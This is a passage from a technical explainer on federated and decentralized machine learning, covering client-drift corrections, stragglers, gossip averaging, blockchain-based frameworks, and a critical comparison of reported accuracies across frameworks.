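Suppose both parties in the example minimize this sum completely in every round. With μ = 0, the model settles at 5 as before. It settles at 6.43 with μ = 1, at 8.33 with μ = 9 and at 8.92 with μ = 90. A larger μ shrinks the error without eliminating it, but also slows training. Each round closes 30% of the remaining distance with μ = 9 and only 5% with μ = 90, so the parties have to choose μ with care. FedDyn, a later method, updates the penalty after every round. *Structural Negative Transfer in Federated Graph Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this makes the local and global solutions coincide, whereas FedProx only brings them close together.

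SCAFFOLD, the method of Karimireddy and colleagues, corrects the direction of each local step instead of its length:

w ← w − η · (gᵢ(w) − cᵢ + c)

Here gᵢ(w) is party i's current gradient, cᵢ is a record of its gradient from the previous round, and c is the average of all the parties' records. Subtracting cᵢ and adding c replaces the party's own direction with the common one. At w = 9, party 1's gradient is 9 and party 2's is −9. Once the records hold these values, c is 0, both corrected gradients are zero, and neither party moves. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) likewise describes the ideal correction as the one that cancels each party's gradient at the joint optimum.

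The records are always slightly out of date, which limits how many local steps the parties can take. Suppose each party records its gradient at the model it received from the server and uses that record in the next round. With five local steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the model oscillates around 9 before settling there, while plain averaging would end at 7.09. With nine or more steps, the oscillations grow without limit because the local models move so far that the recorded gradients no longer approximate the current ones.

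Something similar may explain why SCAFFOLD often fails to beat FedAvg on deep networks, despite its stronger theoretical guarantees. In *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization*, Khandelwal, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) measured the sharpness of the loss, which is its largest curvature in any direction. The theory requires sharpness to stay below a limit proportional to 1/(ηK), where η is the learning rate and K is the number of local steps. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photos, sharpness rose during training to a level that depended mainly on η and hardly on K, so with many local steps it exceeds the limit.

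Khandelwal and colleagues also found that SCAFFOLD's estimate of the joint gradient was worst when sharpness was high, while FedAvg's error was almost unrelated to sharpness. On CIFAR-10, FedAvg ended with slightly lower training losses, such as 0.87 against SCAFFOLD's 0.96 for a network with three convolutional layers. On handwritten digits, where sharpness soon fell, SCAFFOLD reached a loss of 0.0067 and FedAvg 0.0642. SCAFFOLD did well on digits with up to seven such layers, which is good evidence that depth alone isn't the problem. But the networks were small, each step used a party's full dataset, and a correlation does not prove that sharpness is the cause.

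SCAFFOLD also doubles the traffic in both directions, because the server sends c along with the model and each party also returns the change in its record. Each party must keep its record between rounds, so the method suits three hospitals better than millions of phones that may take part only once. *Subspace Optimization for Efficient Federated Learning under Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that these extra vectors are a substantial burden with large models and proposes a version that works in a smaller subspace. *SCAFFOLD under Hessian Similarity* (2026) analyses how quickly the method converges when the parties' losses have similar curvature, the condition under which the two-party example has no drift.

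Unequal amounts of local work cause another error. With five epochs and batches of ten, hospital A takes 100 steps per round and hospital C takes 250. C already has a larger weight in the average because it has more scans, and its extra steps increase its influence further. FedNova removes the extra influence from these steps by normalizing each party's change for the number of steps it took, as *Relative-Error Composite Federated Optimization with One Server-Side Proximal Step per Round* (2026) explains.

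None of these methods is a clear default. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not show that FedProx is faster than ordinary distributed gradient descent. Plain averaging is a sensible first choice when the parties can communicate with the server often, since taking fewer local steps between rounds leaves less drift to correct.

### Stragglers and dropouts

A synchronous round can end only when the server has enough updates, so one slow party, or straggler, can delay everyone. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google handles this on Android phones. Phones report to the server when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network. The server selects a few hundred, sends them the model and waits for a set time. If enough phones send back updates, the server updates the model and ignores any later updates. Otherwise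 it abandons the round. Between 6 and 10% of the phones typically drop out, so the server selects 130% of the number it needs. For a target of 300, it would select 390. If 10% of those dropped out, 351 would remain, and the server could ignore the 51 slowest.

Bonawitz and colleagues at Google chose synchronous rounds partly because secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, needs a fixed group of phones. Asynchronous updates like those of Dean and colleagues would have avoided the waiting in each round.

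Ignoring slow phones can bias the model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that phones with fast processors, good connections and little data are most likely to finish in time. A language model may then reflect the speech of people with expensive phones, and a ranking model may miss the heaviest users, whose large datasets take longest to process.

FedProx lets stragglers send whatever work they have finished. Li and colleagues tested this with up to 90% of the selected devices unable to complete 20 epochs. Using these devices' partial work, instead of discarding it as FedAvg did, made training faster and more stable on all the non-IID datasets. It made little difference when the data were IID, since the remaining devices had much the same data as those whose work was discarded. A party that loses its connection still contributes nothing, and *Overcoming Challenges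 of Partial Client Participation in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that FedProx still depends on synchronous rounds and reliable links.

How much a dropout matters depends on who is missing. *AuditFL* (2026) simulated 50 parties training on handwritten digits, and even when half of the selected parties failed to send an update, accuracy changed by no more than a few tenths of a percentage point. *Keep It Simple* (2023) made individual sites drop out at random. When one site's participation fell from 50% to 25% of the rounds, accuracy dropped by almost 10%, but the drop was below 5% when either of two other sites participated less. The second test is more relevant to a small group of hospitals, because if hospital C is the only cancer centre, the other two cannot replace its scans.

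### When the server fails

Training can usually continue if a party fails, but it stops for everyone if the only server fails. The usual remedy is to save the model and training state regularly. *Flotilla* (2025), a software framework, keeps this information outside the main server so that a second server can resume from the last saved round, though the parties may have to repeat some work.

Google's server consists of many cooperating processes. If an aggregator, which combines updates from some of the phones, crashes, the round loses only those phones. If the master aggregator crashes, the whole round is lost and starts again from the last saved model, because the system does not store updates from an unfinished round. Repeating a round takes some time, but not storing the updates also means that an attacker has no log of individual phones' updates to steal.

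Another solution is to run several copies of the server. *DIST-FL* (2026) tested nine servers with secure hardware. Training continued when four of them crashed, recovered after a short delay when the leader crashed, and stopped when eight failed at once. Bhattacharyya and Kalaimani's *Distributed Federated Learning by Alternating Periods of Training* (2026) instead gives each server its own group of parties. The servers alternate between training with their groups and exchanging models with one another until those models nearly match.

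Backup servers are less useful if they all belong to the same operator and that operator goes out of business or leaves the project. The hospitals would still have their scans and the last global model they received, so each could continue training alone. To keep training together, they would have to find a new operator or exchange updates directly.

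## How do parties train together without a server?

The hospitals can send their models directly to one another instead of looking for a new operator. The most common way to do this is gossip training. Each party takes a training step on its own data and then averages its parameters with those of its neighbours, the parties it exchanges models with. No machine computes the average over the whole network, but each party's values spread from neighbour to neighbour, so after enough rounds all the parties have nearly the same model.

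### Gossip averaging

In one round, party i replaces its parameters wᵢ as follows:

wᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · (wⱼ − η · gⱼ)

Here wⱼ is party j's current parameters, gⱼ is the gradient that party j computes on a batch of its own data, and η is the learning rate. The expression in brackets is party j's model after its local step. Wᵢⱼ is the weight that party i gives to this model, which is zero if i and j are not neighbours. The mixing matrix W holds all these weights, with a row and a column for every party.

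As an example of averaging without training, suppose four parties form a ring and each has a single parameter. Each party averages its own value with those of its two neighbours, giving each of the three values a weight of 1/3.

| Round | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Party 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 4 | 1.33 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.56 | 2.67 | 3.11 | 2.67 | 3 |

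The gap between the highest and lowest values shrinks to a third of its size in every round, from 8 to 2.67 to 0.89. A party's value can move away from the mean for a while, as party 3's does in the first round. The mean stays at 3 because every column of W adds up to 1, so each party's value has the same total weight in the next round.

Gossip averaging predates deep learning, and *Near-Optimal Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization over Networks* (2026) traces it to early work on distributed computing by Tsitsiklis and colleagues. The standard version for neural networks, D-PSGD, comes from *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). D-PSGD reverses the order of the two operations, so a party averages its neighbours' models with its own and then subtracts its own gradient. This lets the party fetch its neighbours' models while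 it computes the gradient, which can hide the communication time completely.

As in federated averaging, all the parties start from the same parameters. After the last round, they can average all their models once more. Any one party's model should also work, since the models are close together by then.

### The spectral gap

How fast the parties agree depends on the eigenvalues of W. Averaging multiplies certain patterns of values across the parties by a fixed number, the pattern's eigenvalue. If all the parties have the same value, averaging changes nothing, so this pattern has an eigenvalue of 1. In a connected network with weights like those above, every other pattern shrinks. The slowest to shrink has the eigenvalue with the second-largest absolute value, ρ, and the parties agree faster when the spectral gap, 1 − ρ, is larger.

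For a ring of n parties with weights of 1/3, the eigenvalues are

1/3 + (2/3) · cos(2πk/n), for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1

With four parties, all the eigenvalues except the first are 1/3 or −1/3, which is why the differences shrank exactly threefold. With 16 parties, the second eigenvalue is about 0.95, so the gap is only 0.05. Differences shrink most slowly when the values rise gradually along one half of the ring and fall along the other. Most parties then have values close to their neighbours', so averaging changes little. Reducing such differences to 1% of their original size takes 89 rounds, compared with five in the ring of four. Doubling the size of a large ring makes the gap about four times smaller.

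During training, the parties also create new differences, because each one's gradient moves its model toward fitting its own data. Suppose party i's loss is ½(w − aᵢ)², where aᵢ is its preferred value, and the four parties' preferred values are 8, 0, 4 and 0. The joint optimum is 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parties settle at 3.02, 3.08, 2.83 and 3.08, so less than 5% of the differences between their preferred values remain. In a ring of 16 whose preferred values follow the pattern that averaging evens out most slowly, 65% would remain. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 would reduce this to 16% but slow training.

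This explains why experiments long disagreed with older theory, which predicted that a small spectral gap would always slow training considerably. In experiments, the shape of the network mattered a great deal when parties had different data, but hardly at all when their data were similar. Takezawa, Koloskova and Stich (2026), in *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD*, traced the mismatch to how the theory handled random noise in the gradients. This noise is independent from party to party, so only a small part of it falls into the slowest pattern.

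Takezawa and colleagues proved that the effect of the noise depends on all the eigenvalues λ, through the average of λ²/(1 − λ²). For the ring of 16, this average is about 1.5, while the older theory used only the slowest pattern's value, 9.1. They also trained 200 parties on the same handwritten digits, keeping the spectral gap fixed while changing the other eigenvalues. The final loss rose with the average, as their theory predicts. In their result, the effect of lasting differences between the parties' data still depends on the gap, which they consider unavoidable with ordinary gossip training.

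### Unequal influence

The network also affects whose data count most. In a ring, every party has two neighbours, but in an irregular network some have more than others. If each party in an irregular network averages its own model equally with those it receives, the columns of W no longer add up to 1. Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning* that a party's influence on the common model is then proportional to its number of neighbours plus one.

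Suppose that hospitals A and C can each reach only hospital B. B has two neighbours and the others have one, so A has 2/7 of the influence, B has 3/7 and C has 2/7. C has half of all the scans but only 29% of the influence. The hospitals can correct this without adding a connection. If C gives its own model a weight of 4/5 and B's model 1/5, the general formula of Palmieri and colleagues gives 20% of the influence to A, 30% to B and 50% to C, which matches their shares of the scans. The models then mix more slowly, because C takes less from the others.

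In tests on handwritten digits, the network connecting the parties made almost no difference when their data was IID (independent and drawn from the same distribution). When only one party had images of a certain digit, the network's size and connections affected how well the other parties learned that digit. A group of hospitals should therefore avoid putting its only cancer centre at the edge of the network with default weights.

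### How training scales

With n parties and K rounds, Lian and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient of the joint loss shrinks at the rate

O(1/K + 1/√(nK))

once K is large enough. A small gradient means that training has nearly reached a point where further steps bring no improvement. The second term eventually dominates, so doubling the number of parties halves the number of rounds needed for the same result. Training through a server has the same rate. The proof assumes that the losses are smooth, that the gradient noise and the differences between parties are bounded, and that the network is connected.

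For a ring in which all parties draw on the same data, the number of rounds that counts as "large enough" grows with the ninth power of n, so doubling the ring multiplies it by 512. If each party has its own part of the data, it grows with the 13th power, so doubling the ring multiplies it by 8,192. These are worst-case guarantees, and later proofs improved them. For similar data, *Exponential Graph is Provably Efficient for Decentralized Deep Training* (Ying, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) lists a seventh power for the ring, and Takezawa and colleagues reduced it to a fifth power, so doubling the ring now multiplies the bound by 32.

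Lian and colleagues saw nearly ideal scaling on small rings. To reach a given training loss on small colour photos, one machine needed about 80 epochs, four machines needed 20 and 16 machines needed five. In the ring of 16, each machine was also linked to the one farthest away, which helped information spread. Their method was up to ten times as fast as server-based training on slow networks, but there was little difference on fast ones. These tests are good evidence for the speed of gossip training. However, one owner controlled all the machines and could divide the data freely, so the tests are not good evidence for how well the method works across hospitals with different patients.

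### Traffic and better networks

The traffic in one training round depends on which parties exchange models. With 50 parties, a model of size L and a server, each party uploads one model and downloads one, for a total of 100L. If every party instead sends its model to every other party, the total is 50 × 49 × L = 2,450L. On a ring, each party sends its model to two neighbours, so the total is again 100L.

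The ring therefore doesn't reduce the total, but it spreads the load. The server has to handle all 100L itself, while a party on the ring sends 2L and receives 2L. The disadvantage is slow agreement, shown in the last column for the worst pattern of differences and without further training:

| Network | Total traffic per round | Traffic at the busiest machine | Rounds to reduce disagreement to 1% |
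|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 100L | 100L | 1 |
| Everyone to everyone | 2,450L | 98L | 1 |
| Ring | 100L | 4L | 874 |
| Exponential graph | 300L | 12L | 14 |

If the parties needed near-perfect agreement, the ring would be by far the least efficient option, at 87,400L. Gossip training works on a ring only because the parties can tolerate some disagreement, at least when their data are similar.

The exponential graph in the last row is a better compromise. Ying and colleagues number the parties and connect each one to the parties 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places ahead of it. With 50 parties, each has six connections. The longer connections carry information across the network quickly, and the spectral gap is 2/7, compared with about 0.005 for the ring.

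A party can use these connections one at a time. In this one-peer version, each party receives a single model per round, from one place ahead in the first round and two places ahead in the second, and the distance keeps doubling each round. Suppose the four parties again start with 8, 0, 4 and 0, and each averages its value equally with the one it receives. After the first round they have 4, 2, 2 and 4. In the second round, each averages with the party two places ahead, and all four have exactly 3. With 16 parties, reaching the average takes four rounds. The average is exact only if the number of parties is a power of 2.

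Ying and colleagues tested these networks on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photos, using 256 graphics processors in 32 servers. The one-peer version finished in 1.5 hours and reached 76.30% accuracy. The ring took 1.8 hours and reached 75.58%, while the full exponential graph took 2.5 hours and reached 76.28%. The accuracies differ little, as one would expect when every server has similar data.

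This design assumes that any machine can connect to any other. Hospitals can arrange this over the internet, but sensors and drones can reach only devices within radio range. MATCHA, an earlier method, starts from a given network, divides its links into sets in which each device has at most one partner, and activates these sets at random. *Air-Plan* (2026) points out that MATCHA ignores radio channels and cannot choose a network automatically. It addresses both problems for devices that combine their updates "over the air", which means they transmit at the same time so that their signals add up.

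Other methods change the averaging rule. In *Towards Decentralized Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues argue that a suitable W is hard to find and tune in practice. They randomly pair a low-loss party with a high-loss one and move the two models toward each other. This took about 30% less communication than D-PSGD. But one party occasionally has to collect everyone's loss values to sort the parties into low-loss and high-loss groups, so some central coordination remains.

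Parties can also speed up the averaging itself. Earlier accelerated methods used separate phases for communication, but the method in *Near-Optimal Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization over Networks* also processes new data in every communication round. Its guarantees are for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one, so they do not directly apply to neural networks.

Gossip training can continue when a party drops out, whereas losing the server would stop centralized training. Martínez Beltrán and colleagues note that parties can keep track of which others are still responding. But if two parties that aren't neighbours fail, a ring splits into separate groups, whose models then drift apart. Extra links make such a split less likely and also increase the spectral gap. Slow parties still delay training with D-PSGD because it is synchronous, so each party has to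 wait for its neighbours.

### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain lets parties that do not trust a central record-keeper agree on what happened and whose turn it is, whereas gossip training solves a different problem. A blockchain stores entries in blocks, each containing a hash, or short fingerprint, of the one before, so anyone who alters an old block must recompute all the later ones.

Kuo and Ohno-Machado (2018), in *ModelChain*, proposed such a system for hospitals. Only the participating institutions can use it, and every site keeps a copy of the whole chain. ModelChain does not average models. It passes one model from site to site, like Shokri and Shmatikov's round-robin schedule, but a rule called proof-of-information decides who goes next. In their example with four sites, training goes as follows:

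1. Each site trains its own model. Site 1 has the lowest error, 0.2, so its model becomes the common starting point.
2. The other sites test this model on their own data. Site 2 reports the highest error, 0.7, and so gets to update it.
3. Site 3 has the highest error on the new model and updates it next. Then it is site 4's turn, with an error of 0.3.
4. After its update, site 4 still has the highest error, now 0.2. Training stops, and this becomes the final model.

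The site with the highest error wins the bid because its data is assumed to improve the model the most. But its error may also be high because its labels are wrong. It would then update the model and probably still have the highest error, which would end the training before the other sites had contributed. The blockchain cannot prevent this. It can prove that site 2 reported an error of 0.7, but nobody else can check the figure without seeing site 2's data.

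Kuo and Ohno-Machado acknowledge that every site can follow the others' errors, that adding entries can be slow, and that the rule may keep training going for too long. They suggest limiting the number of updates or stopping once the error reaches a set level. Adding a block requires solving a computational puzzle, so participants with most of the computing power could rewrite the record. They consider this risk minimal among healthcare institutions, which is reasonable but also weakens the case for using such puzzles.

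Storage also limits model size. Kuo and Ohno-Machado calculate that a model with 1,000 input features takes up about 8 megabytes, the default maximum for one entry in the blockchain software they considered. The 168-megabyte speech model of Dean and colleagues would not fit. Kuo and Ohno-Machado propose a design but report no experiments.

In the Swarm Learning system that Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues tested, a new member registers through a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, and receives the current model. The members train locally until they meet agreed conditions for synchronizing. An elected leader then merges their parameters, and the next round begins. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* expects every member to serve as leader at some point.

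If the leader collects and returns the models directly, a round among 50 members takes 98L of traffic, nearly as much as with a fixed server. The leader can combine the models with a plain average, a weighted average, a median or another method. Most of the experiments used a plain average. The 2021 paper's formula for the weighted average presumably contains a misprint, because it divides by the number of members one time too many, which would shrink all the parameters.

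Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues tested the system on gene activity measurements from more than 16,400 blood samples, collected in 127 clinical studies, and on more than 95,000 chest X-rays. They ran 16,694 analyses with between three and 32 members, and the joint models generally did better than those of single members. The experiments covered members that joined late and differences in data between hospitals. But all the members were software containers on two servers in one place, so the experiments could not show how the system handles slow connections between real hospitals or disputes over who may join.

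Later work applied the method to other medical tasks. *SwarmMAP*, a system for identifying cell types, used three peers to represent three institutions. The peers averaged their models after a fixed number of batches, weighting each model in proportion to the size of its peer's dataset. The system ran on Hewlett Packard Enterprise software, and one of the software's five main components manages the company's licences, so the members depend on a common supplier even without a central server.

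*Swarm learning network for privacy-preserving and collaborative deep learning assisted diagnosis*, a study of bone fractures at several centres, argues that the blockchain's record could help pay hospitals for their contributions. The record can show who sent an update and when, but a separate test is needed to measure how much the update improved the model. A blockchain also does not hide updates from the members who receive them.

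Three hospitals that know one another could get most of these benefits with less overhead by taking turns as coordinator in a fixed order, signing every update and each keeping a copy of the log. A blockchain is more useful in a large group whose membership changes and whose members can't agree on one of them to keep the list.

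## How accurate are the models that each framework produces?

When all parties' data come from the same source, joint training usually produces a model about as accurate as pooled training does, while training alone produces a much less accurate one. On harder tasks, the accuracy of joint and pooled training can differ by several points. Many comparisons also vary factors other than the framework, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one framework is better.

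### Updating only some parameters

Handwritten digits are so easy to read that most methods score well on them. Shokri and Shmatikov therefore also used SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs. Each small colour image is centred on one digit, but many include distracting objects at the sides. The researchers trained on 100,000 of these images and tested on 10,000 others.

The table gives each framework's highest accuracy, in percent, with two kinds of network. The simple network connects every neuron to all the neurons in the next layer. The convolutional network detects small patterns across the whole image.

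| Images and network | All parameters updated | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | One party alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple | 98.10 | 98.00 | 97.07 | 91.71 | 88.32 |
| Digits, convolutional | 99.17 | 99.14 | 98.71 | 96.45 | 93.16 |
| House numbers, simple | 84.76 | 83.94 | 78.33 | 65.42 | 51.36 |
| House numbers, convolutional | 92.99 | 93.12 | 89.86 | 74.81 | 81.82 |

Shokri and Shmatikov present the 10% and 1% figures for the convolutional network in their introduction as the accuracy of parties that share that fraction of their parameters. But the table belongs to an earlier experiment on selective SGD, in which a single learner updates only the parameters with the largest gradients at each step. Its caption names selective SGD and gives neither a number of parties nor a schedule. The results for many parties come afterward, and only as graphs. The middle columns therefore most likely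 describe one learner with all the training images.

If so, the 93.12% is evidence that training can work well with sparse updates, up to a point, but not that parties can keep their data apart without losing accuracy. When the convolutional network changes only 0.1% of its parameters per step (about 314 of 313,546), its accuracy on house numbers falls to 74.81%, lower than that of a party training alone on a hundredth of the images.

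The graphs cover joint training with 30, 90 and 150 parties. With the round-robin schedule, the best accuracy almost equaled that of pooled training. Sharing just 1% of the parameters gave higher accuracy than training alone, and the number of parties affected accuracy less than the fraction of parameters they shared.

The graphs do not isolate the effect of the framework, because the pooled model had more data. Each party had a random 1% of the dataset, so 30 parties together had at most 30% of the images available to the pooled model. If the parties' samples were independent, even 150 parties together had only about 78%. The small gap is more impressive given this difference in data.

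### All four frameworks on the same images

Lyu and colleagues made a more direct comparison in their 2019 paper. They used the same two kinds of network, and their pooled model had exactly the images that the parties held. With equal shares, each party had 600 digits or 1,000 house numbers. For distributed training, they used the round-robin schedule and had each party upload 10% of its changes. The decentralized system was their own blockchain framework, which gives better models to parties that contribute more. These are the accuracies with 50 parties after 100 rounds:

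| Images and network | Alone | Pooled | Distributed | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple | 88.80 | 96.85 | 97.35 | 95.21–96.23 |
| Digits, convolutional | 94.05 | 98.58 | 98.83 | 98.07–98.22 |
| House numbers, simple | 59.18 | 87.15 | 89.21 | 86.34–86.57 |
| House numbers, convolutional | 81.60 | 95.44 | 96.19 | 94.83–95.18 |

The ranges for decentralized training cover three variants, in which the parties are all alike, share different fractions of their updates, or have different amounts of data.

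Much of the benefit of collaboration came from the first few parties. On house numbers, the simple network reached about 58% accuracy when a party trained alone and 75.40% when four parties pooled their images. Adding another 46 parties raised accuracy to 87.15%.

The experiment favours collaboration in several ways. All the data were IID, so the parties did not have to reconcile different kinds of images. Each score is the best from 100 rounds, and a real group could not identify the best round without a separate set of test images. For standalone training, Lyu and colleagues report "the worst accuracy", apparently the weakest party's, while the decentralized score is the strongest party's. The gap of about 27 points on house numbers is therefore larger than a typical party's gain. Still, the choice of party is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since all the parties had random samples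 of the same size.

Lyu and colleagues' decentralized system comes within 2% of pooled training, as they write. They also write that it comes within 2% of distributed training, but that gap was sometimes larger. With four parties and the simple network on house numbers, the decentralized variant with identical parties scored 73.74%, compared with 78.34% for distributed training.

### Can selective sharing beat pooling?

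Distributed training produced more accurate models than pooled training in all eight of the house-number comparisons by Lyu and colleagues, by 0.75 to 2.94 points. This is surprising, because the pooled model was trained on the same images with no restrictions on how to use them.

Their explanation comes from Shokri and Shmatikov, who argued that selective updates act as regularization, which reduces overfitting. Like randomly disabling neurons, updating only a few parameters at a time might keep the weights from jointly memorizing the images.

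The 2015 results barely support this. Updating 10% of the parameters beat updating all of them in only one of the four rows, by 0.13 points, or 13 of the 10,000 test images. With a test set that size, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.26 points.

The leads in the 2019 paper are too large to dismiss in this way, but they may come from a weak baseline. The pooled models of Lyu and colleagues scored 87.15% and 95.44% after training on 50,000 images of house numbers. Those of Shokri and Shmatikov scored only 84.76% and 92.99% after training on twice as many. More data should help, so the difference of about 2.4 points presumably reflects training settings or scoring. With 50 parties, distributed training led pooled training by less than that, 2.06 points for the simple network and 0.75 for the convolutional one, so better tuning of the pooled model might remove the lead.

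The round-robin schedule is another reason for caution. The parties take turns improving the same global model, so one round is much like one pass through the pooled images in 50 blocks. With IID data, one would expect a result close to that of pooled training. Uploading only the largest 10% of the changes also makes the global model change less in each turn, somewhat as a lower learning rate would. Pooled training with a lower learning rate might have done equally well.

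If regularization were the cause, it should help most when there are few images to learn from. The simple network's results fit this pattern on house numbers, where distributed training led pooled training by 2.94 points with four parties and 2.06 with 50. But on digits, distributed training matched or slightly trailed pooled training with four and 15 parties, and led only with 30 and 50.

Training loss provides a more direct test, because a regularizer should make a network fit its training data less closely while improving its results on new data. *Safeguarding Privacy* (Bodonhelyi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with networks that detect mind wandering, disengagement or boredom from videos of students' faces. Each student was a separate party, and the networks were tested on students whose videos were not used for training.

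Federated averaging did better than pooled training on four of the five datasets. On the disengagement dataset, its F1 score was 57.4, compared with 51.4 for pooled training. (The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases that the network finds.) The pooled network seems not to have trained well, since it ended with a higher training loss than the federated one. Bodonhelyi and colleagues suggest regularization as one explanation, but this seems less likely because regularization should have given the federated network the higher loss. The scores also varied a lot between the five runs, with standard deviations on the disengagement data of 6.0 points for pooled training and 4.6 for federated averaging.

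Selective sharing may have some regularizing effect, but none of these experiments shows that it does. A convincing test would require tuning both methods equally well, adding standard regularizers to the pooled model, and repeating the training from many random starting points.

### Can peers beat a server?

Medjadji and colleagues report a large advantage for training without a server. They divided the 60,000 handwritten digits evenly among three to eight simulated parties, which trained a simple network for ten rounds of three epochs each. In the decentralized version, all the parties were connected to each other. In the semi-decentralized version, a different party combined the models each round.

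| Parties | Server | Semi-decentralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.45% | 96.31% | 97.84% |
| 4 | 91.47% | 97.43% | 97.61% |
| 6 | 90.78% | 97.22% | 97.50% |
| 8 | 89.83% | 97.06% | 97.16% |

With equal averaging, there should be almost no difference between the first and last columns. If eight parties all receive one another's models, each of them computes

wᵢ ← (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈)/8

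A server that gives the parties equal weight computes the same average and sends it back. If the parties start from the same parameters and train on the same batches in both systems, the two systems produce identical models after every round. Different random batches would cause small differences, but they are very unlikely to cause a gap of 7.3 points.

Medjadji and colleagues attribute the decline in the server's accuracy to each party having fewer images. But the parties in the decentralized version had equally few images, and their accuracy hardly fell. Combining all the models on one machine doesn't seem to explain the decline either, since the semi-decentralized version also does this and still reached 97.06% accuracy with eight parties.

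The server's 89.83% accuracy is suspiciously low. Each of the eight parties had 7,500 digits, and in experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a simple network trained on pooled data reached 91.68% with only 2,400 digits and 95.17% with 9,000. The settings were different, but this suggests that a party could have done better alone than with the server.

The gap therefore probably comes from the implementation. The server may have combined the models before all of them arrived, or the simulator may have measured accuracy at a different point in the round. With eight parties, the server runs took about 22 minutes, compared with 31 for the decentralized runs. That would fit a server that did not wait for all the models, but it could also have other causes. Until someone finds the cause of the accuracy gap, these figures are not good evidence that removing the server makes models more accurate.

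### Medical data

Digits and house numbers do not represent hospital records well. In *Med-MMFL*, Chhetri, Niroula and colleagues (2026) compared pooled training with six federated algorithms on five medical datasets, each combining several kinds of data, such as X-rays and written reports. They divided each dataset among three or five parties in different ways, some IID and some not, and averaged results over three runs.

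In the table below, the second column of scores shows the best result of any algorithm on any division of the data. The last column shows plain federated averaging on the most uneven divisions. Where there are two values, the first is for five parties and the second for three. All scores range from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Task | Pooled | Best federated result | Federated averaging, uneven data |
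|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours on MRI scans | 84.9 | 84.1 | 81.2, 81.8 |
| Detecting findings from chest X-rays and reports | 92.4 | 84.8 | 82.7, 84.1 |
| Matching X-rays with heart recordings and blood tests | 41.4 | 38.1 | 31.4, 33.3 |
| Answering yes/no questions about pathology images | 87.1 | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| Answering questions about X-rays and patient records | 52.4 | 51.6 | 51.4 |

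Chhetri and colleagues conclude that the gap is typically below 1 to 1.5%, except on the chest X-rays, where it is nearly 7%. In their own results, however, the X-ray gap is 7.6 points, and the matching task is a second exception, with a gap of 3.2 points.

These gaps make federated learning look better than it would be in practice, because the best federated result is the highest of 18 to 42 combinations of algorithm and data division, depending on the dataset, while there is only one pooled result. Hospitals have to choose an algorithm before they know which will work best, and they can't control how their patients differ. If they used plain federated averaging on very uneven data, they would lose three to four points on the tumour task and eight to ten on the X-ray and matching tasks. On the two question-answering tasks, they would lose less than one point, if anything.

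Chhetri and colleagues also tested the algorithms with the tumour scans divided according to which of the five centres had contributed them. The best algorithm scored 82.4 on this split, which was 2.5 points below pooled training.

Differences between the parties' data do not explain the large gap on chest X-rays, since the best federated score was lower with an IID division (83.5) than on uneven data (84.8). Client drift, in which local models move toward their own parties' data, should be weak in the IID case. The training settings may therefore be responsible, and tuning them might close part of the gap.

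The choice of algorithm can matter more than the choice of framework. On the matching task, federated averaging scored between 31.4 and 38.1 across all the divisions, while SCAFFOLD ranged from 11.6 to 26.9 and FedNova from 9.3 to 11.9. FedNova may have scored so low partly because it used a different optimizer from the others. FedProx was the most dependable on uneven data, with the best result in seven of 16 settings.

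Chhetri and colleagues also use regularization to explain why federated training sometimes does best, as it did on pathology images. They argue that the differences between parties add useful randomness to training. But the highest score on that task came from the IID division, where the parties differed least. That score was the best of 18 results and led by only 0.7 points, so chance could explain it.

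### When must joint training generalize worse?

In *Scaling Law Analysis in Federated Learning*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) derived upper bounds on the generalization error of federated averaging among n parties and of pooled training on the same data. They define this error as the expected loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. They also found the number of parameters that minimizes each bound.

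They then proved that, as the number of training rounds goes to infinity, the best bound for federated training is worse than the best bound for pooled training if

n > ρ^(1/(γ − 1))

Here ρ depends on the ratio of the two batch sizes and on how much the parties' data differ. It equals 1 if the batches are the same size and the data are IID. The exponent γ describes the random noise in the gradients. The proof assumes that the parties' average noise covariance is smaller than that of pooled training by a factor of about n^γ.

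The theorem rests on several other assumptions:

- The gradient noise has a normal distribution, and its covariance stays roughly constant during training.
- Near the minimum, the loss is shaped like a bowl, so the gradient grows in proportion to the distance from the minimum.
- The noise in the final parameters and the curvature of the loss have the same principal directions.
- For each framework, there is a single best model size, with worse bounds on either side.

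The condition also requires γ to be greater than 1, which Chen and colleagues assume rather than derive. But averaging n independent, equally noisy gradients reduces the covariance by a factor of n, which corresponds to γ = 1. The condition can be written as n^(γ − 1) > ρ, so in this case it fails for IID data with equal batches, where both sides equal 1.

Chen and colleagues estimated from their experiments that γ is 1.3 to 1.5 and ρ is 2.0 to 2.4. With these values, the condition requires more than about four parties at one extreme and more than about 19 at the other. It would not hold for the three hospitals, so the theorem does not apply to them.

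Even for larger groups, the theorem does not prove that one method generalizes worse than the other, because it compares only upper bounds. If one method's error is at most 10% and another's is at most 8%, the first may still have the lower error. A model with a larger generalization error can also do better on new data if its training loss is low enough.

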